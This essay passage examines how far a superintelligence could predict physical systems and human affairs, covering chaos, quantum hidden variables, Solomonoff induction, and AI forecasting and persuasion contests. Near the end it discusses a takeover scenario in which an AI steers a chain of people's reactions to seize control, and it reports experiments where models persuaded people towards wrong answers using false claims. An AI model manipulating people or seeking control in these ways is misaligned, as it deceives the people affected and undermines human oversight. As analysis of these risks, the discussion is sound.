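Hassanzadeh and colleagues also mention an older estimate that forecasting the weather purely from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years of records and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day that closely resembles today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns. Claims that a prediction is impossible often depend on a particular method. Lorenz's limit is better supported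 because it comes from the behaviour of the atmosphere, and no AI has yet exceeded it in a real forecast.

### Hidden variables

Vallati's solution depends on hidden variables, facts missing from quantum theory that would determine the result of every measurement. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that one kind of hidden variable cannot reproduce the predictions of quantum theory.

A later version of his proof is short. A source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. The first laboratory measures either property A₁ or property A₂ of its particle, the second measures either B₁ or B₂, and every result is +1 or −1. Suppose that hidden variables fix all four possible results in advance, and that neither laboratory's choice affects the other's result. Then for every pair of particles:

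A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

The second bracket is zero if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and the first is zero if they differ. The other bracket is 2 or −2, so the total is also 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* notes that several experiments since the 1970s have confirmed violations of such limits.

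At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false, but it need not be determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem*, the theorem excludes theories that satisfy a locality condition, which roughly means that what happens in one laboratory cannot instantly influence the other. It does not exclude deterministic theories that violate this condition. A few physicists instead suppose that the laboratories' choices and the particles were correlated all along. This idea, called superdeterminism, seems to require an extraordinarily contrived beginning for the universe.

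The best-known deterministic theory is Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position, and the wave function, which standard quantum theory uses to calculate probabilities, guides its motion. When a particle passes through a screen with two slits, its initial position and wave function completely determine which slit it goes through and where it lands, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*. The theory is nonlocal, so it is consistent with Bell's theorem.

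Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, but it gives the same predictions as standard quantum theory because nobody knows the particles' initial positions precisely enough to do better. *How does Quantum Uncertainty Emerge from Deterministic Bohmian Mechanics?* (2016) describes the usual assumption, called quantum equilibrium, that the positions are distributed according to the square of the wave function's magnitude. An observer can measure a position more precisely, but the measurement changes the wave function and makes the particle's later motion less certain. In *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí argue that a Bohmian universe must therefore look random to anyone inside it.

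If Bohmian mechanics is true, a superintelligence could know the exact laws and still be unable to predict when a particular atom will decay, because it would be inside a universe where matter is normally in quantum equilibrium. Vallati confused determinism with predictability when he assumed that a deterministic universe would be "fully predictable". The machine could do better only if it found matter that was not in quantum equilibrium. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that some such matter might survive from the early universe, but nobody has found any.

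In *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (2010), Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner tried to prove that no future theory could predict better than quantum theory. Their proof assumes that experimenters can freely choose what to measure. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, objected that the proof misused this assumption, because it would make Bohmian mechanics incompatible with free will. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, finds an error in that kind of criticism, but also an unwarranted assumption elsewhere in the original proof. He concludes that quantum theory is sure to give the best possible predictions only when the outcome is completely certain or completely uncertain.

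If Lin is right, a better theory might turn some 70 percent chances into 80 percent chances, but fair quantum coin tosses would stay at 50 percent. No such theory exists. Even with a theory that removed all quantum randomness, chaos would still limit prediction, because a superintelligence would have to measure the positions of an enormous number of particles.

Quantum randomness also matters less in everyday life than Guinn suggests, because randomness in single atoms usually averages out unless a chaotic process magnifies it. He warns that chaos can quickly magnify quantum fluctuations, so that accurate predictions on the human scale may be impossible beyond "a few minutes, hours or days". That may be true of a pinball or a thunderstorm, but astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead.

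### Acting without long forecasts

Anyone who argues that chaos would limit a superintelligence to roughly human ability also has to explain why chaos has not held people back more. People two thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today and lived under the same physical laws, but they could not build aircraft or forecast tomorrow's storm. Their descendants learned to do both by finding regularities earlier generations had missed. A critic who claims that a superintelligence would be only slightly more capable than people would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities. The arguments from chaos and quantum randomness do not show this, and recent progress in weather forecasting is evidence against it.

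The statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable after its details have become unpredictable. For example, anyone can predict that Guinn's repeated formula will give a value between −2 and 2 after 200 steps, even though nobody can predict the value itself from an ordinary measurement. Guinn points out that a superintelligence would have no advantage over people here. It might have an advantage in more complicated systems. Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence could predict the statistics of chaos better than people can and could find patterns they have missed. But they also describe systems whose statistics change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started, where even a statistical forecast can fail.

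A slight advantage in prediction can also matter a lot if it applies to many decisions. Suppose a trader makes 10,000 equal, independent bets at even odds, with a 51 percent chance of winning each one. The expected gain is 200 times the stake, with a standard deviation of about 100 times the stake, so the trader has about a 98 percent chance of making a profit. Guinn accepts this point and notes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

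People also succeed by avoiding chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them. They keep it away from the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. Similarly, builders don't need a weather forecast to keep rain out of a house, because a roof works whenever it rains.

A system that nobody can predict for long may still be controllable. Suppose a machine could measure the position of Heninger's pinball to within 0.1 millimetres after each bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to about 0.5 millimetres by the next bounce, when the machine would correct it again. No forecast of the ball's path would stay accurate beyond a few bounces, but the machine would only need to predict as far ahead as its next correction. With fast enough corrections, it could keep the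 ball between the disks indefinitely.

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke showed how small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern. The system's sensitivity helps, because a small push can have a large effect. In the early 1980s NASA engineers used close passes of the Moon and small amounts of fuel to send a spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it was not designed to visit. This used the same sensitivity that makes the motion of three bodies hard to predict in Guinn's example. Some unstable systems can be stabilized without measurements. For example, a pendulum can balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

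Controlling an unstable system requires access to it, quick measurements, enough force and continual intervention. Opponents can also work against the controller. John von Neumann reportedly hoped in the 1940s that people would control the weather by small interventions at its unstable points, but nobody has come close. A superintelligence might therefore be very good at running a factory full of unstable processes but have little control over a hurricane.

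### What an ideal predictor needs

Solomonoff, who modelled the growth of machine intelligence, also worked out in theory how well the best possible predictor could do. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It uses every program that computes probabilities for the next digit, and gives a program K bits long an initial weight of 2^(−K), so shorter programs start with more weight. After each digit appears, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that digit. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

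In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on the method's errors. Suppose that the digits come from a source whose true probabilities some program of K bits can compute. Let pₜ be the true probability that digit t is a 1, and qₜ the predictor's estimate. The expected total of the squared errors, even over an infinite sequence, satisfies:

Σ (pₜ − qₜ)² ≤ (K × ln 2) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35K.

The total is finite because the correct program is in the mixture from the start. Its initial weight is 2^(−K), so the predictor always gives the observed digits at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the correct program gives them. This limits how far the predictor can fall behind the correct program overall, and every inaccurate estimate counts towards this limit. If the correct program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347 on average, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

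The proof covers random sources as well as deterministic ones, as long as their probabilities are computable. If each digit is truly random, with a 70 percent chance of being a 1, the predictor will learn to assign a 70 percent chance to a 1, which is the best possible forecast. A deterministic source is the special case in which every true probability is 0 or 1. The guarantee would not apply in a deterministic universe whose laws no computer could follow, such as the one Penrose imagined.

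No real machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. The idealised agent AIXI combines this kind of predictor with planning, so engineers could only approximate it too. Solomonoff induction's limit on errors applies only to predicting the next observation from all the earlier ones, not to forecasts far ahead. An ideal predictor that observed Guinn's formula running from an arbitrary starting number, with every measurement accurate to 10⁻¹⁰, would learn to predict each next value almost perfectly. But it could predict little about the value 100 steps later except how often the formula produces numbers in each part of its range.

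## How far human affairs can be predicted

Many accounts of a superintelligence's power assume that it could foresee elections, wars and people's reactions to its plans much better than any person. Meteorologists can estimate a limit for weather forecasts from equations that describe how air behaves. Nobody has comparable equations for a parliament or a crowd, so researchers have to infer the limit for human affairs from how well people and machines have predicted them so far.

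### Irreducible uncertainty

Suppose that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know beforehand. If a forecaster gives it a probability of q, the expected Brier score is:

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

The last term is the penalty for the forecaster's own error, and it is zero when q is 0.7. The other 0.21, which is 0.7 × 0.3, remains however skilled the forecaster is, and statisticians call it irreducible. A perfect forecaster will therefore average 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.22 of someone who says 60 percent or the 0.25 of someone who says 50 percent.

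Nobody observes the 70 percent, because the event simply happens or doesn't. Checking many forecasts together doesn't reveal it either. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 percent to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. Perhaps each event really had a 70 percent chance, in which case nobody could have expected to beat 0.21. But perhaps half of them had a 90 percent chance and half had a 50 percent chance. A better-informed forecaster who could tell the two halves apart would then expect to average:

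0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17.

The first forecaster's record could look the same in both cases.

"Everything anyone could know" is also a vague standard. When a prime minister secretly decides to call an election, the public doesn't know, but the prime minister does, and so does a spy who reads the prime minister's messages. The maximum possible accuracy is therefore higher for a forecaster with better access to information, just as the right probability for Laplace's urn changed when someone learned what was in the other urns.

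A good record puts an upper limit on the irreducible part. If a forecaster averages 0.08 over a very large number of questions, the irreducible part of those questions can't average much more than 0.08, though it could be anywhere from there down to almost zero.

### The case for a low ceiling

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), argues that intelligence brings diminishing returns over longer horizons. A sophisticated model may easily beat a rule of thumb when predicting a few days ahead, but both get worse further ahead, until the model has no advantage. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, because so many people are reacting to one another. On this view, an AI engineer could be far better than a human one, while an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human chief executive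 with AI advisers.

Their evidence includes cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army, from research by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
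| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman think executives and politicians make the longest-range decisions, yet these groups score lower than the professionals. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

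Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, replies that the data have a simpler explanation. If executives also need other talents, such as charisma, companies will have to accept less intelligence to get them. Suppose a job depends equally on nine unrelated talents, including intelligence. People at the threshold of the top 0.1 percent for the job as a whole will average only about one standard deviation above the mean in each talent (3.09 ÷ √9 ≈ 1.03). A machine might not have to trade intelligence for other talents.

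The table also has a trend that doesn't fit Barak and Edelman's account. Executives at larger companies, who presumably have to plan for more people over longer periods, score higher than those at smaller ones. The division between jobs is also doubtful. A reader of the essay pointed out that scientists plan for the long term too, citing Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof.

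Heninger accepts that intelligence may bring smaller gains where events are chaotic. He doubts that this would let people with narrow AI tools keep up with a superintelligence, because people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They think people are already close to the irreducible error in this area. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the writer Scott Alexander calls the forecasting prediction a great test case. He usually disagrees with them but had found no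 decisive refutation. Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify how large a lead would be meaningful, which makes the prediction harder to test.

Individual lives have been hard to predict as well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on about 4,200 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and eviction. The data included nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers used a score on which 0 means no better than guessing the average for every family and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

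This result shows that rich data and the methods of the time were not enough. It is weaker evidence about what is possible, because the teams knew the outcomes of only about 2,100 families, too few to find subtle patterns among 13,000 variables. The surveys also missed most of what happened in the families' daily lives. In 2023, a model that Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained on the records of millions of Danes predicted early deaths better than older methods did.

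### AI forecasters against people

The Forecasting Research Institute compares people and machines on ForecastBench, whose questions are all about events that have not yet happened, so no system can have seen the answers in its training data. A program generates some questions from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia, and the institute takes others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Superforecasters answered a sample in 2024. The newest systems have answered none of those questions, so the institute adjusts everyone's Brier scores for question difficulty.

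In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

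The gap between AI models and superforecasters seems to have closed a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

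"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if Cassi were exactly as good as the superforecasters, luck alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead about 41 percent of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16, which gives more reason to suspect that those systems are slightly worse.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and bots on the same questions. In the spring of 2026 ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 of them, on subjects from petrol prices to nuclear risks. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. When the answer to a yes-or-no question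 turns out to be yes, the bot team scores:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A negative score means the professionals did better than the bots. The last column below converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to the correct answer if the professionals had given it 70 percent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
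| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In the latest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), the difference between the two teams was far too small to show that either was better. Individually, four human professionals still ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots did not by itself help.

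Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human forecasters on traditional questions, though the Metaculus results are stronger evidence that they equal them than that they beat them.

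### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it could lose business if customers decided an AI was just as good. Its paper *Not So Fast* (2026) nevertheless identifies problems with ForecastBench that anyone can check. The superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In earlier randomised trials, teams consistently beat individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. The Metaculus contest avoids much of this problem because its professionals answered current questions and could talk to one another.

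Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices supplied with the questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found, after correcting for the number of tests, that none beat those prices. A Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity on the market questions may therefore mean only that both roughly matched the market. This weakens the case for the AI, but the superforecasters didn't show any judgement beyond the market's on those questions either.

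Another concern is that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance, as a superforecaster notes in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. If 20 inferior systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass 64 percent of the time. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still had that lead in April. By July, however, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 entries above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard.

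Good Judgment's evidence that its superforecasters outperform AI is thin. It cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market, and says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its probability at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast fell below 90 at one point. But this advantage is tiny, since a forecast of 92 percent scores 0.0064 when the event happens and a forecast of 100 percent scores 0, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 100 percent also gets the worst possible score if the event doesn't happen.

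### Trials of persuasion

Someone who can change people's minds has less need to predict them. Heninger suspects that there is a limit to how persuasive a superintelligence could become. If brains are chaotic, it couldn't simulate a particular person accurately enough to test arguments on the simulation and choose the one that works. He offered no trial data, but several research groups have since run experiments.

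In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as the human debaters.

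Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. They paid 1,242 people to take part in an online quiz, with bonuses for correct answers. In some groups, a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. People followed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human persuaders who could also earn a bonus. The people Claude steered towards wrong answers earned less, so it did lead them to act against their own interests. But they stood to lose little, and the human persuaders had no special training.

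*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest experiment, which involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on a 100-point scale of agreement. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. Training a model specifically to persuade helped much more, raising its effect by up to 51 percent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

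These results weaken Heninger's argument about simulation, because the AIs persuaded people without a detailed model of anyone's mind. They also give little support to the idea that a machine could talk anyone into anything. The participants were paid for their attention, whereas people outside a study can close the window, ask a friend, or hear an AI argue the opposite case.

### What parity would show

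Alexander proposes testing whether AI forecasters stop improving now that they have reached the level of the best human forecasters. If they stop there, he thinks there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about persuasion and research as well. If they go far beyond it, he thinks we should expect the same in other skills. In July he thought the answer would start to become clear within a year.

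Parity alone is weak evidence of a ceiling, partly because it is recent. The bots' small gain between spring and summer 2026 can't show whether progress has slowed. Even a long plateau could have another cause, because bots and people read the same news and consult the same markets, and so may share blind spots. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI researchers often predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, which suggests that the superforecasters were below the ceiling on that subject.

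It would be more informative if the models clearly beat the best human forecasters, because that would prove that the best human scores were not the limit. The published scores would still be compatible with either a large or a small room for improvement. If 0.07 of the superforecasters' score of 0.081 is irreducible, a perfect forecaster would gain only 0.011, less than the models were gaining each year. If only 0.02 is irreducible, a perfect forecaster could cut the score by three-quarters. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander likewise accepts that a barrier exists but says it could be close to today's best forecasts or "light-years beyond".

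Most of these contests also involve questions that resolve within months. They hardly test Barak and Edelman's claim about plans that take years.

### Speed, scale and small advantages

A machine that forecasts no better than the best people could be far more useful, because it is faster and cheaper. Alexander asked one AI forecaster whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecaster took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7 percent chance. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

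Speed lets small advantages accumulate. A company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If the story is true, the AI didn't need remarkable foresight on any one question, since about 225 successive gains of 5 percent, or roughly one a day, would have been enough. But the founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

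An AI also needs less foresight if it can correct its mistakes. AI Impacts describes a kind of story in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control. Suppose such a plan requires ten people in turn to react as expected, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of being right about each. The plan will work only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the AI can notice each failure and try once more with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 90 percent (0.99¹⁰). To do as well without second attempts, it would have to be right about each person 99 percent of the time.

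To choose between actions, people need to forecast what each would cause, but the contests rarely test such forecasts. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters. The institute has begun using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

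Political actors can't undo a failed move and try again from the same position. A trader who makes a bad bet loses the stake but can bet again the next day, while a failed coup or an exposed deception warns everyone who could prevent another attempt. Opponents may also have their own AI forecasters, so a speed advantage would matter most to whoever had it first.
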